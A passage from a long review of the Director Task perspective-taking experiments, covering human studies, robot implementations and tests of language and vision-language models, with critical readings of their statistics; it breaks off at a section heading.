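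Even so, the experiment allows another explanation of egocentric errors. A follower who is used to cooperative speakers can reasonably expect an instruction to identify the right object among everything the follower can see. Checking every instruction against what the director can see would then take effort and rarely change the choice. A follower who skips the check is assuming that the director has already allowed for the hidden objects. That assumption is usually correct in conversation, but the experiment's critical trials are scripted to make it fail.

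Followers can reasonably decide to save effort, but their choice of object is still wrong, however cooperative the director is. We therefore can't tell from an error rate on scripted trials whether followers were unable to use the director's view or had little reason to expect that they would need to.

Expectations about the speaker are probably not the whole explanation either. In a pilot study with their simpler grid of shapes, Hawkins and colleagues paired followers with an artificial partner that deliberately gave descriptions that fit both a shared object and a hidden one. This partner was as unhelpful as the scripted directors, yet followers almost always avoided the hidden objects. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of what the partner could see took little effort with the simple grid. The original grids had more objects and more closed slots, and may have required enough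 effort that people neglected to do this.

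## 2004–2020: Does the task measure theory of mind or attention?

A follower who reaches for the smallest candle, which the director can't see, may have trouble using what the director knows. Or the follower may have trouble ignoring the best match for the instruction when it sits in one of several off-limits slots in a crowded grid. That could be just as hard with no director. To separate the two explanations, psychologists removed the director, replaced him or changed what he saw. These changes became much easier to make once the director was only a picture.

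### The director on a screen

Apperly and colleagues developed a computer version of the task, which Dumontheil and colleagues used in their 2010 study. It shows a 4 × 4 set of shelves holding eight objects. The director stands behind the shelves, and five of the slots are closed on his side. A recorded voice gives an instruction such as "Move the small ball left", and participants drag an object with the mouse. On one experimental trial, the director can't see the competing object, a golf ball, so the right choice is a tennis ball.

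With a recording, all participants hear the same words at the same pace, and experimenters can change one detail of the scene without changing the rest. Gorilla offers other researchers a free adaptation of this version, the *Online Director Task*. AI researchers later copied the format because a vision-language model can take a picture as input but can't do the task in person.

The drawback of the on-screen version is that nobody is really giving instructions. Keysar and colleagues had made sure that followers believed the director was another participant, whereas people at a screen have to pretend that a figure in a picture can see some objects and not others. Rubio-Fernández compares this to testing a tennis player against a wall.

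### Children correct themselves less often

In *Perspective taking in children and adults*, Epley, Morewedge and Keysar (2004) tracked the eyes of children aged 4 to 12 and adults during the game. Both groups were equally likely to look first at the object hidden from the director, but adults more often went on to choose the one the director could also see. Epley and colleagues conclude that adults start out as egocentric as children but are better at correcting themselves.

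As in the 2000 experiments, the first looks may only reflect how well the hidden object fitted the words. The difference in final choices is harder to dismiss, but it does not show which ability the children lacked. Correcting a first impulse requires holding back a response, which children get better at with age whether or not another person is involved.

A later study suggests that more than self-control is at work. Anderson, Liberman and Martin (2023), in *Shared social groups or shared experiences?*, found that 4- to 6-year-olds made more errors when the director was their caregiver than when she was an experimenter they had just met. They cite a similar result for adults playing with a friend or a stranger. The closed slots are no harder to ignore when a parent sits behind them. People may instead assume that someone close to them shares their view, and so check less often. (A child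 might also simply concentrate less when playing with a parent.)

### The same objects, with and without a director

Dumontheil and colleagues gave the computer task to 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27, first with the director and then with only the rule about grey backgrounds. The closed slots were the grey ones, so the rule excluded the same objects as the director's view. Participants had to remember a restriction and resist choosing the golf ball in both conditions, but they had to think about what someone else could see only when the director was present.

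Participants made far more errors with the director. On experimental trials, the condition accounted for 77% of the variance not explained by other effects. On control trials, where a toy plane replaced the golf ball, the condition made no reliable difference.

Accuracy improved in parallel under both conditions from childhood to late adolescence. The oldest adolescents, aged 14 to 17, did as well as adults with the grey-slot rule but worse than adults with the director. Dumontheil and colleagues infer that the memory and self-control needed for the task mature first, and that people keep getting better at using theory of mind afterwards.

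The evidence for that last step is modest. In the director condition, the oldest adolescents and the adults differed by about half a standard deviation, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), although the test of whether the age difference depended on the condition was significant (p = 0.03). Symeonidou, Dumontheil and colleagues (2016), in *Development of online use of theory of mind during adolescence*, found a similar pattern in 65 participants.

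Correct responses were also faster with the director than with the rule, so participants who took his view into account were probably not just translating it into a rule about grey slots. Dumontheil and colleagues speculate that what changes in late adolescence is how readily people consider the director, rather than how efficiently they do it.

One weakness of this design is that the rule always came second, after participants had followed 64 instructions. The experimenters chose this order so that nobody would carry the rule over to the director, but it meant that participants had more practice by the time they used the rule. Apperly and colleagues avoided the problem in 2010 by giving the director to one group and the rule to another, and they still found more errors with the director. Legg and colleagues repeated that comparison online in 2017 and added a third version. They analysed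 results from 79 adults, who each did only one version. The table gives the share of experimental trials on which participants clicked the object behind the barrier.

| Version | All experimental trials | Object behind the barrier fits better | Both objects fit equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director, opaque barriers (Level 1) | 15.8% | 21.3% | 10.4% |
| Director, red see-through barriers (Level 2) | 10.0% | 16.5% | 3.5% |
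| Rule, no director | 3.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

With opaque barriers, participants made half as many errors when the two objects fitted equally well as when the hidden one fitted better. The weighted model of Heller, Parisien and Stevenson predicts this ratio, but participants would also produce it if they occasionally ignored the director completely. Error rates also varied widely between participants. With opaque barriers and a better-fitting hidden object, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points, considerably more than the mean.

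The red barriers tested whether people make errors because they misjudge what the director sees. A blue mug behind a red barrier looks purple to him. When he asks for "the largest blue mug", he can see the largest mug but would not call it blue, so the follower has to work out how it looks from his side. If errors came from misjudging the director's view, this harder judgement should have produced more of them. It produced slightly fewer, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

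Legg and colleagues conclude that people usually infer the director's view correctly, but that doing so uses mental capacity, which leads to mistakes elsewhere. They point out that a demanding second task increases errors with the rule as well as with the director. However, the red barriers may not have made the task much harder. On the experimental trials, the right object was always in an open slot, so participants could ignore everything behind a red barrier without working out any colours.

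The rule comparison has a more general limitation. A follower with a director has to work out alone what followers in the rule condition are told, which is to "ignore everything on a grey background". The extra errors with the director show that working this out and applying it is difficult, but the difficulty need not involve reasoning about minds.

### A camera in the director's place

In *Mentalizing or submentalizing in a communication task?*, Santiesteban, Shah and colleagues (2014) replaced the director with a camera. Participants still had to work out the view from the far side of the shelves, following written instructions about the objects as they would appear in the camera's photograph. Each participant did both versions, and half started with the camera.

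They hypothesized that people solve the Director Task by working out which objects are in front of the director, without representing that he *sees* them. They call this "submentalizing", the use of general mental processes that give the same results as thinking about minds. If people had particular trouble thinking about the director's mind, they should do better when he is replaced by a camera, which has no mind.

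They did not. Averaged over all trials, accuracy was 79% with the director and 80% with the camera. Accuracy was 53% on experimental trials and above 90% on both kinds of control trial, so the usual difficulty was certainly present. (The scoring gave half a point for moving the right object in the wrong direction, so the other 47% were not all choices of the hidden object. Scoring only the choice of object gave the same pattern.)

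This suggests another explanation of the rule results. The grey-slot rule may be easier because participants don't have to work out what is visible from another position, whether a person's or a camera's.

Santiesteban and colleagues also compared 20 autistic adults with 18 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. Fifteen of the autistic participants had earlier taken a test in which people explain the behaviour of characters in stories. They averaged 8.8 points out of 16, while a comparison group averaged 13.3. However, the autistic group was 52% accurate on the experimental trials of the Director Task, and the non-autistic group was 54% accurate.

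Begeer, Malle, Nieuwland and Keysar had found much the same in 2010. Autistic adolescents and adults did as well as others in the communication game but used fewer words for mental states when retelling a story. Begeer and colleagues took the good results in the game as evidence that autistic people do not have a generally deficient theory of mind, while Santiesteban and colleagues took the same combination of results as evidence that the game does not require theory of mind.

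Each conclusion depends on which of the two tasks one trusts as a measure, so the scores alone can't establish either. The samples were also small. In the camera study, the standard error was 9 percentage points in each group, so the data are compatible with a true difference between the groups of around 25 points in either direction. The comparison between camera and director is more precise because the same people did both.

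Participants might also have treated the camera as if it could see. Santiesteban and colleagues reply that this claim needs independent evidence, since otherwise defenders of the mentalizing account could explain away any result with an object. Rubio-Fernández instead argues that the figure on the screen had no more of a mind than the camera did, so people may have treated the two alike because neither had any mental states to think about. On her view, the experiment shows how people respond to pictures, which leaves open how they respond to real people.

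### A director who knows too much

Rubio-Fernández therefore tested 21 pairs of students, none working for the experimenter. The partners sat opposite each other at separate screens, each showing a 2 × 2 grid. The follower saw four objects, one on a grey background. The director saw only the other three, because her grey cell was empty. An asterisk marked the object she had to describe. The objects were in different positions on the two screens, so she could not describe them by location.

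For the first half of the game, the screens worked as the experimenter had explained. Then, on seven of the remaining trials, Rubio-Fernández secretly shifted the grey cell on the director's screen, so that the director could see the object the follower thought was hidden. On one of these trials, the director saw an orange fish and a blue fish, and asked for "the orange fish". On the follower's screen, the blue fish was on grey. If the director couldn't see the blue fish, she could have just said "the fish".

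The clue was subtle, because people often mention a colour when they don't need to. Even so, 17 of the 21 followers said afterwards that the instructions had contained too much information. One of them thought the director was just being helpful. The other 16 suspected she could sometimes see what was in the grey cell, and each could describe at least one trial that had made them suspicious.

Their eye movements fitted these reports. The 16 looked at the grey cell less and less during the first half, as they got used to the game, then more once the descriptions became odd. Four of the other five said they had tried to block out the grey cell. All 21 followers always clicked on the right object, so a score based on choices would not have distinguished between them.

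Rubio-Fernández draws two arguments from this. The first is that a follower can pass the Director Task by selective attention, here by concentrating on the unmarked cells. The four followers who tried to concentrate on those cells would look like ideal perspective-takers by the usual measures, but they missed what the director's words revealed about her knowledge.

Second, looking at a hidden object need not be a failure of theory of mind. People know and talk about many things they can't currently see. The Director Task requires followers to set this aside and assume that the director knows only about the objects in her view. The 16 suspicious followers were thinking about what the director knew while they watched the grey cell.

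The figure of 16 out of 21 has no comparison group, such as pairs whose grey cell never moved. The questionnaire also asked followers directly whether they had suspected the director, which could have suggested the idea to them. Rubio-Fernández reports that 16 is significantly more than chance, but the test assumes that half would become suspicious by chance, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. The examples followers gave are better evidence, because they would have found it hard to produce such examples without noticing something.

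The claim that four followers relied on selective attention has less support. On average, between 6% and 17% of their looks went to the grey cell, compared with the 25% expected if they had looked equally at all four cells. They had not ignored it completely, and Rubio-Fernández acknowledges that the eye data are too limited to confirm the strategy. This matters little for her first argument, which requires only that the strategy would work, as the rule experiments had already shown even on 4 × 4 grids.

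But those same experiments count against her further suggestion that adults do badly because the task puts heavy demands on their attention. People given the rule have to ignore the same objects, and they make few errors. If most followers with a director had relied on this strategy, they would have made few errors too. Attention therefore doesn't explain why so many people fail, although it can explain how someone passes.

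The second argument is a reason not to treat glances at the closed slot as a sign of egocentrism, but picking up the hidden object is still a mistake.

### One worked example

In 2020, Wang and colleagues asked whether people fail the task because they never work out how the director's view limits which objects she could mean. In their first experiment, they told all 68 participants that the director couldn't see the objects in the closed slots and didn't know about them, so she couldn't ask for them. Participants also saw the shelves from her side.

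Two groups then got different versions of the "short torch" example. The experimenter told one group only that they would have to consider the director's perspective. The experimenter took the other group through the reasoning, pointing out that the director could not mean the shortest torch and must mean the middle one.

Participants given only the general reminder chose the hidden object on 56% of experimental trials, compared with 5% for those given the full example. On average, the reminder group did not get a trial right until their fourth or fifth attempt, while the full-example group usually succeeded on the first or second.

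The second experiment, with 100 people, separated the two halves of the explanation. The table shows the rates of egocentric errors.

| | Told which torch she means | Not told which torch she means |
|---|---|---|
| **Told which torch she can't mean** | 9% | 21% |
| **Not told which torch she can't mean** | 13% | 38% |

Errors fell by a statistically reliable amount only when people were told which torch the director meant. People also made fewer errors when told which one she could *not* mean, but the results varied too much between people for that difference to be reliable. Wang and colleagues conclude that listeners know they should consider the speaker's view but often don't work out how it changes the meaning of her words.

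The 56% reflects, at least in part, how often participants used their ability to take the director's view when nobody had shown them how it applied. They are unlikely to have acquired a theory of mind from a few sentences about torches, so the figure cannot measure how many of them lacked that ability. The torch example also gives participants the conclusion, much as the grey-slot rule does, so some of the gap between the director and rule conditions in earlier studies may come from differences in what the experimenters explained.

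Wang and colleagues argue that the example did more than clarify the instructions, because people who had heard it still made some errors after their first correct answer. Those errors are not decisive evidence, since people also make mistakes on tasks they understand. The example could even have taught a shortcut. All the critical instructions used words like "short" or "large", so a participant who learned to take the middle one of three similar objects would do well without thinking about the director.

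### What a test-taker has to do

To choose correctly in the standard task, a person or machine must ignore the closed slots and decide which of the remaining candles is the small one. The arbitrary rule tests just this ability, because the test-taker is told which slots to ignore. A test-taker that fails with the rule can't do this filtering, so its errors with a director are not evidence about perspective-taking. If it succeeds with the rule but fails with a director, it either misjudges what the director can see or doesn't use what it has worked out.

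The camera requires the test-taker to work out what is visible from another position, but not to attribute knowledge to anyone. If spatial reasoning is enough for the task, scores should be equal with a camera and a director. Equal scores don't show that the test-taker lacks any concept of seeing.

A worked example requires the system to apply the reasoning to new objects. A tester can check whether the system is simply choosing the middle candle by including trials in which all three candles are in open slots, so that "the small candle" means the smallest.

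With Rubio-Fernández's shifted cell, the test-taker has to do more than ignore the marked cell. It has to remember the hidden object and notice that the director's words make sense only if she knows about that object. The test-taker's choice of object doesn't show whether it noticed this, so the tester also has to ask.

A test-taker's choice could reveal more if the director knew about an object he could not see. If he put the smallest candle into its closed slot himself, he may well mean that one when he asks for "the small candle". A test-taker that leaves out the closed slots, or considers only what the director can see, will choose the medium candle. One that ignores the director will choose the smallest, but it will do the same in the standard trial, where he doesn't know that this candle exists. The correct choice differs between the two trials even though the grids look identical,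 so a test-taker has to consider what the director knows to get both right.

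## 2005–2025: Robots and text-based agents take the follower's role

A person who asks a robot for something often gives a description that fits several objects in the room, and the robot may see some that the person cannot. *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005) describes two studies in which people preferred a robot to respond to a request it found ambiguous by either asking what they meant or taking their perspective and acting on it. Taking a person's perspective is fairly straightforward to engineer, because a robot that tracks where objects are can calculate which ones the person can see.

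### A separate set of facts for each person

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) built such a robot, Leonardo, and describe it in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*. Leonardo combines readings from its sensors into records of individual objects. For example, if one camera detects a red button and another detects a light at the same spot, the robot creates a single record of a lit red button. To estimate what a person believes, it repeats the process using only what that person can see. Both sets of records have the same form, so the robot can compare them and find where the person's beliefs differ from its own.

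Leonardo's tasks relied on people's movements, not speech, so the robot didn't have to interpret phrases like "the small candle". Sarthou, Mayima and colleagues (2021) added language in *The Director Task*, which proposes the psychologists' game as a test for robots. Their robot ran on DACOBOT, a system with one knowledge base for the robot and another for the human, according to JointAction4HRI, the French research project behind it. A later LAAS page, *WP4 Joint Action Planning and Execution*, describes the system's parts in more detail.

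Suppose that a robot with this system plays the follower in the candle trial.

1. Its sensors locate the shelves, the three candles and the director. A program called Overworld combines the readings into a three-dimensional model of the scene.
2. Overworld turns the geometry into short statements, for example that a certain candle is in a certain slot.
3. It then does the same from the director's position, taking into account his field of view and anything that blocks it. The closed back of one slot lies between him and the smallest candle, so his set of statements does not include that candle.
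4. A second program, Ontologenius, keeps the two sets in separate knowledge bases and adds whatever follows from them. If a cup is on top of a table, for instance, it adds that the table is under the cup.
5. When the director asks for "the small candle", the robot looks for candles in *his* knowledge base and takes the smaller of the two it finds there.

| | Robot's own knowledge base | Director's knowledge base |
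|---|---|---|
| Candles listed | small, medium, large | medium, large |
| Match for "the small candle" | the smallest (egocentric error) | the medium one (correct) |

The result depends on which knowledge base the robot searches in the last step, which a programmer chooses in advance. In the weighted model of Heller, Parisien and Stevenson, the robot's weight on the shared objects is always 1. Wang and colleagues found that people often know what the director can see but fail to use that knowledge to interpret his words. This robot should have the opposite weakness, because it always uses its estimate of the director's view, but the estimate is wrong if the sensors misplace his head or miss a barrier.

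LAAS describes these separate knowledge bases as a way to give the robot theory of mind. That description is generous for the candle trial, because the same calculation would work if a camera replaced the director. The calculation closely resembles what Santiesteban and colleagues call submentalizing. But a third program, Mementar, also keeps a timeline of past facts for each person, so the robot could in principle consider that a director who had put the smallest candle into its slot himself might mean that one.

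The director's knowledge base is also limited because the robot derives it from its own model of the scene. An object that only the director can see is therefore missing from both. If he asks for "the candle" and his knowledge base contains none, the robot can infer that he means something it hasn't seen, but it can't identify or locate the object.

A robot may also find that several objects in the person's view fit what the person said. In *Which one?*, Ros, Lemaignan and colleagues (2010) developed strategies for this case that use the robot's stored knowledge about objects to help it clarify what the person meant. They tested the strategies in simulation and on two real robots.

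### What the 2021 robot demonstrated

Sarthou and colleagues chose the Director Task because everyday scenarios are realistic but contain many conditions an experimenter can't control, which makes it hard to test a specific behaviour. The task is easy to reproduce, and it requires a robot to combine perspective-taking with planning, stored knowledge, object handling and communication.

They report that their robot can perform the task "in its nominal cases", meaning when everything goes as intended. This is an achievement for a system with so many parts, any of which can spoil a trial. But they demonstrate the ability rather than measure it. The paper's abstract gives no error rate or comparison with human followers, and it offers challenges and evaluations for other researchers to take up.

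Even a perfect score would be little evidence that the robot would consider a partner's view without being programmed to, because its designers built that step in. The score would mainly measure whether its sensors, geometry and language processing are accurate enough for the step to work. According to *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), early robot systems generally relied on hand-written rules of this kind, while later ones learned to predict what a partner sees. Nobody has written a rule telling a general language model whose view to use, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it considers a partner's view.

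### A household described in words

Patania, Annese and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PerspAct* with a text-only simulated household in which two language models play the director and the follower. The follower reads a description of what it can see, so the study does not test whether a model can work out visibility from a picture. Prunty and colleagues tested that in March 2026.

Each player can see their own location and the ones next to it. The director stays in one place and answers questions. The follower can move, open containers, take an object or ask the director a question. In most scenarios the household contains two objects of the same type, such as a red tie and a blue tie, and the director wants one of them. The follower learns from the instructions that the director "only knows what he sees from his location".

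Patania and colleagues compared two followers, both running on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025 that much stronger models have since overtaken. The baseline follower reads its situation and responds with an action. The other, called PerspAct, uses ReAct (for "reason and act"), a method in which it writes down a thought, chooses an action, reads what happened and repeats. Each follower played each scenario five times, with up to 15 steps per trial.

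The seven scenarios vary who sees which object. The last two columns show how often the follower took the wrong object first.

| Scenario | Follower sees | Director sees | Wrong first picks, baseline | Wrong first picks, PerspAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (director names the exact object) | both | both | 0% | 0% |
| Persp | both | only the right one | 0% | 0% |
| Near (follower is closer to the right one) | both | both | 0% | 0% |
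| Far (follower is closer to the wrong one) | both | both | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden | neither | the right one | 0% | 0% |
| Distractor | only the wrong one | only the right one | 100% | 60% |
| NotThat | only the wrong one | both | 100% | 100% |

Persp is the closest to the classic task, and neither follower made a mistake there. It resembles the trials with two identical yellow balls more than the candle trial, so a follower who ignored the director's view and guessed would have about a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five trials right. But five trials are too few to show that a follower never errs. In Legg and colleagues' online study, people chose the hidden object on 10.4% of trials of this kind, and a follower with that error rate would have a 58% chance of making no mistakes in five trials.

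Distractor is another, harder test of whether the follower uses the director's view. For example, the follower sees only a red tie, and the director sees only a blue one somewhere else. When the director asks for the tie, the follower should infer that there is another one, because the director can't see the red tie. Taking the red tie is therefore an egocentric error. The baseline made this error in all five trials and PerspAct in three. Patania and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the director, who did not adapt his request to what the follower could see.

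The wrong picks in Far and NotThat are different because the director can see the object that the follower takes, so considering his view does not rule it out. Patania and colleagues accept that taking the only visible match in NotThat may be a reasonable shortcut, since the follower has no sign that another exists.

### Does reasoning before acting help?

The abstract of *PerspAct* states that explicit cues about perspective, combined with active exploration, "significantly improve the model's interpretative accuracy and collaborative effectiveness". The results do not support this. The two followers' first picks differed in accuracy only in the Distractor scenario, where PerspAct was correct in two of five trials and the other follower in none. If the followers were equally good, PerspAct would have made both correct picks by chance about 22% of the time.

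The next table shows how many steps the followers took and how many questions they asked. The planner, Fast Downward, is a conventional program that searches for the shortest sequence of actions to the right object. It works from the full layout, so its figures show what is possible with complete information and are not a fair target for a follower that has to find out where things are.

| Scenario | Steps: baseline | Steps: PerspAct | Steps: planner | Questions: baseline | Questions: PerspAct | Questions: planner |
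|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Persp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Near | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Far | 5.6 | 5.4 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Distractor | 6.4 | 5.6 | 2 | 3.4 | 3 | 0 |
| NotThat | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1 |

Across the seven scenarios, PerspAct averaged 4.1 steps per trial and the baseline 4.2, and both asked about 1.9 questions. The two followers received the same instructions, so the experiment can't measure what explicit cues about perspective contribute. Patania and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion, describing "modest gains in efficiency". The difference may be small partly because o3-mini already reasons internally before it answers, so writing out a thought adds less.

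Both followers averaged one question in Base, where the director had already named the exact object. They also averaged one in Persp, where the shared view settles which object he means, so asking in Persp does not necessarily mean that they did not rely on his view.

The follower's question in Persp was probably a routine start rather than a sign of doubt. A companion study, *Who Sees What?* (Annese, Patania and colleagues, 2025), tested a ReAct follower with o3-mini in the same seven scenarios. In the condition closest to PerspAct, the follower averaged exactly one fewer step and one fewer question in every scenario than in *PerspAct*. Separate runs would hardly produce that pattern, so the two papers probably report largely the same trials, with *PerspAct* counting an opening question that *Who Sees What?* leaves out. First picks in Far do differ, by one trial in five. Whether the follower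 used the director's view after asking depends on his answer. It had to work out which tie he meant if he said only "the tie", but not if he mentioned the colour.

### Examples from a planner

Annese and colleagues tested whether worked examples would help the follower decide when to look, ask or act. They had Fast Downward record all the actions it considered while searching for a solution, and extracted three kinds of example. The first followed the best path to the goal, the second followed paths that led to new information, and the third compared the best action at a given point with the alternatives. o3-mini then wrote a reason for each action. The follower saw examples from six scenarios before playing the seventh.

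The examples did not improve the agent's first picks, which were right in 23 of 35 trials without examples and in 21 or 22 with them, depending on the kind of example. The best set of examples reduced the average number of questions per trial from 0.91 to 0.83 and the average number of steps from 3.11 to 2.97, which are very small changes given only five trials per scenario.

Annese and colleagues explain the pattern across scenarios with three separate demands. A follower has to ignore objects the director can't see, imagine what might be in places that only he can see, and judge whether a question or a search is worthwhile. They conclude that the follower is flawless at the first and fails at the second, and compare this with the human results of 2003. The comparison does not work, because people failed to ignore an object the director couldn't see in 30% of the 2003 experimental trials.

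The second demand doesn't explain the results well either. In Hidden, the follower has to consider places it can't see, and its first pick was right every time. Unlike Distractor and NotThat, Hidden has no matching object in view. The follower therefore seems able to search for something unseen, but doesn't when a plausible object is already in front of it.

Most of the results fit a much simpler rule, which is to take the nearest object that matches and to search or ask if there is none. This rule gives the right object in Near and Hidden and the wrong one in Far, Distractor and NotThat. Annese and colleagues describe the follower as grabbing the closest match and asking if unsure. The rule doesn't determine which object to take in Persp, where both are close, so the correct picks there are the best evidence that the follower used the director's view. But the follower played the same scenario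 repeatedly, and a fixed habit, such as taking the object listed first, could have produced the right answer every time. Swapping the two ties so that the other one is hidden from the director would test this.

### Followers that imitate children

In a third study, *Growing Perspectives*, Patania, Annese and colleagues (2025) tried to make the follower egocentric. They used two stages from Robert Selman's theory of how children learn to take other people's perspectives. At Stage 0, children assume that others think as they do. At Stage 1, they realise that others may have different information. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rewrote each scene as a child at one of these stages might describe it. A Stage 0 description lists what the child sees, and a Stage 1 description adds that the other person may not see all of it. o3-mini then played the follower in three conditions, receiving the child's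 description, the child's description with the name of the stage, or a neutral description with the name of the stage.

In the simpler scenarios, where the follower could not move, Stage 0 followers never failed, and Stage 1 followers failed in only one condition, in 25% of trials. In two complex scenarios, where the follower could move, Stage 0 followers failed in 30%, 40% and 20% of trials in the three conditions, and Stage 1 followers never failed. Even in the complex scenarios, most trials with egocentric descriptions succeeded, so the paper's statement that these descriptions led to "consistent task failures" is too strong.

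The difference in the complex scenarios is still fairly large, at nine failures in 30 trials against none in 30, with five runs of each scenario. A Stage 0 description may leave out useful information, which would explain some of the failures without any egocentric reasoning. That can't explain the failures in the condition with a neutral description, but the difference there was only two failures in ten trials against none.

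GPT-4o also did not sustain the imitation. Its opening descriptions matched the intended stage, but after the director made his request, the follower's reasoning no longer met the criteria for Stage 0. Patania and colleagues suggest that the option to ask questions may have contributed. Being able to question the director gives the follower a hint that the director knows where the object is, so the follower may treat him as someone with knowledge of his own. The task's format could therefore make a model look better at perspective-taking than it would without the hint.

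### What a question costs

A correct choice is also weaker evidence that the follower considered what the director can see if the follower is allowed to ask questions. A follower unsure which candle the director wants can ask him and avoid an egocentric error. One that asked before every choice could get every trial right without ever considering his view. Researchers therefore have to count questions as well as errors, and check whether only one object visible to both already fit the director's request when the follower asked.

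Asking a question is worthwhile when *p* · *E* is greater than *Q*, where *p* is the chance that the follower's best guess is wrong, *E* is the loss from a wrong pick and *Q* is the loss from asking a question that settles the matter. Suppose a follower in the candle trial gives the hidden candle a 23% chance of being the one the director means, and a wrong pick wastes ten seconds. Guessing then loses 2.3 seconds on average, so a two-second question is worth asking and a three-second one is not. A follower that makes full use of the director's view is already certain which candle the director means, so any question about the candles wastes time.

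Annese and colleagues think the planner's examples failed partly because o3-mini acts as if asking questions carries almost no penalty. That would explain too many questions, but not too few. In Near, both partners could see both objects, and only a question could settle which one the director meant. The follower took the closer object straight away, and Annese and colleagues counted no questions. It couldn't tell Near from Far before its first pick, so in Far it presumably did the same and asked only after its mistake. It behaved more as if a wrong pick carried almost no penalty. That is nearly true in this household, where the trial continues until the follower finds the right object, but a wrong pick would matter more if a robot were handing someone medicine.

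Knowing when to ask is only part of the skill. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites Zhang and Choi's distinction between deciding whether clarification is needed, choosing the question and using the answer. It also cites a medical study, MediQ, in which simply instructing language models to ask questions could worsen their performance. In the Director Task, the wording of a question can itself be egocentric. "Do you mean the smallest candle or the medium one?" will confuse a director who sees only the medium and large candles and would call the medium one "the small one".

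A robot with a separate knowledge base for the director could act when exactly one object in that knowledge base fits his words, and otherwise search or ask. In the text household, it would take the right object in Persp without asking. In Near and Far, it would find two matches and ask which one he meant. In Distractor, it would find no match and start searching instead of taking the red tie. It would still fail in NotThat, because the director's knowledge base would list only the tie that both partners can see.

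## March 2026: Multimodal models in the occluded grid

In March 2026, Prunty and colleagues gave models a picture of the shelves, so the models had to find the objects and work out which ones the director could see. The follower in the text household, by contrast, read a list of what it could see. The researchers describe their study as the first to use the Director Task with multimodal language models, also called vision-language models.

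All four models tested came from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, GPT-4o from November 2024, and o3 and o4-mini from April 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores apply only to that generation. o3 and o4-mini reason before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini don't by default, but every model could call a tool to write out its reasoning first.

### The generated grids

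A program generated 8,000 grids of 4 × 4 cells. The columns are labeled A to D from the model's left, and the rows 1 to 4 from the top, so a model can answer with a cell name such as C2. Cells with a dark background have an opaque back, so the director can't see into them. The share of the other objects that fit the director's description ranges from 30% in the easiest set of grids to 90% in the hardest.

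In Keysar and colleagues' study, followers learned what the director knew by swapping places with him. A model can't do that, so it has to get this information from the instructions. The appendix gives two versions. One explains that the dark cells are blocked from the user's view and that the user wants an item "that they can see". The other describes the transparent and opaque backs and adds that the user has never seen the grid before and doesn't know where the items are. Either version gives the model enough information to rule out hidden objects, but the second requires it to infer that the user can't mean one.

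Some requests name only a kind of object, such as "red book". Others add a size ("largest"), a vertical position ("topmost" or "bottommost") or a horizontal one ("leftmost" or "rightmost"). The requests also include "from your point of view" or "from my point of view". This phrase changes the right answer only for "leftmost" and "rightmost", because partners who face each other agree about which shelf is at the top. It doesn't affect which objects the director can see. It is meant to catch models that reverse left and right automatically.

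### One trial, cell by cell

In the paper's example, the director asks for the "rightmost blue, non-striped item of clothing from my point of view". Cells A1, C3, D1 and D4 each hold a blue, non-striped item of clothing.

The director's right is the model's left, so column A is farthest to the right for him and column D farthest to the left. That would make A1 the rightmost item, but A1 has an opaque back. Of the other three, C3 is farthest to his right, so he must mean C3. A model that leaves out part of this reasoning ends up elsewhere:

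| What the model takes into account | Cell it chooses |
|---|---|
| The blocked cells and the director's left and right | C3 (correct) |
| Only the director's left and right | A1 (hidden competitor) |
| Only the blocked cells | D1 or D4 |
| Neither | D1 or D4 |

The hidden item is a competitor only for a model that has already reversed left and right. A model that relies entirely on its own view picks D1 or D4, both of which the director can see. If researchers counted only choices of the hidden competitor as egocentric errors, they would record none for that model on this trial.

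### What a hidden match costs

The paper's main comparison covers requests with a position word "from my point of view". The first two columns of figures give each model's accuracy when no hidden object fitted the request and when one did. The last two columns come from an appendix analysis that excludes trials requiring a left–right reversal and adds requests with a size word or just a name.

| Model | Main comparison, no hidden match | Main comparison, hidden match | No reversal needed, no hidden match | No reversal needed, hidden match |
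|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 37% | 98% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 66% | 17% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 13% | 61% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 8% | 74% | 20% |

The main comparison mixes two difficulties. GPT-4o-mini, in the last row, seems to lose almost nothing when a hidden object fits the request only because it was already failing for another reason. With nothing relevant hidden, it got 63% of the vertical requests right and 1% of the horizontal ones. An ordinary average would be 32%, but the paper reports 10% because it averages on a log-odds scale, which gives scores near zero much more influence.

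The last two columns therefore better measure how much a hidden match lowers performance. Every model lost about 40 points or more. o3 is the clearest case, since it made almost no mistakes except when a hidden object fitted the request.

It is hard to say whether 59% is bad by human standards. Prunty and colleagues did not test people on their grids, and human scores vary too much between versions of the task for earlier studies to serve as a baseline.

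### The same grids in text

Some of these errors could come from misreading the image. A model might mistake a hat for a cup, misjudge a size or overlook a dark background. Prunty and colleagues therefore made a text copy of every grid, which lists the contents of each cell with properties such as colour and a number for size. Cells the director can't see into are marked "BLOCKED".

Without the left–right trials, accuracy on the text grids averaged 95% when no hidden object fitted the instruction and 42% when one did. On the pictures, it fell from 74% to 29%. The models did better with text, so reading the pictures was part of the difficulty, but a hidden match lowered accuracy by at least as many points with text as with pictures.

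This rules out the explanation that the models failed only because they couldn't make out the picture. The text grids also labeled what the director could see, so the models didn't have to work that out. They still had to connect the label with the request and conclude that the director could not mean an object in a blocked cell. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues found in 2020 that people often fail at this step.

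The text-grid results don't show that the models had particular trouble with another person's view. Testing for that would require a version with no director and a plain rule to ignore every blocked cell, like the grey-slot rule used with human participants.

### Were the wrong answers hidden objects?

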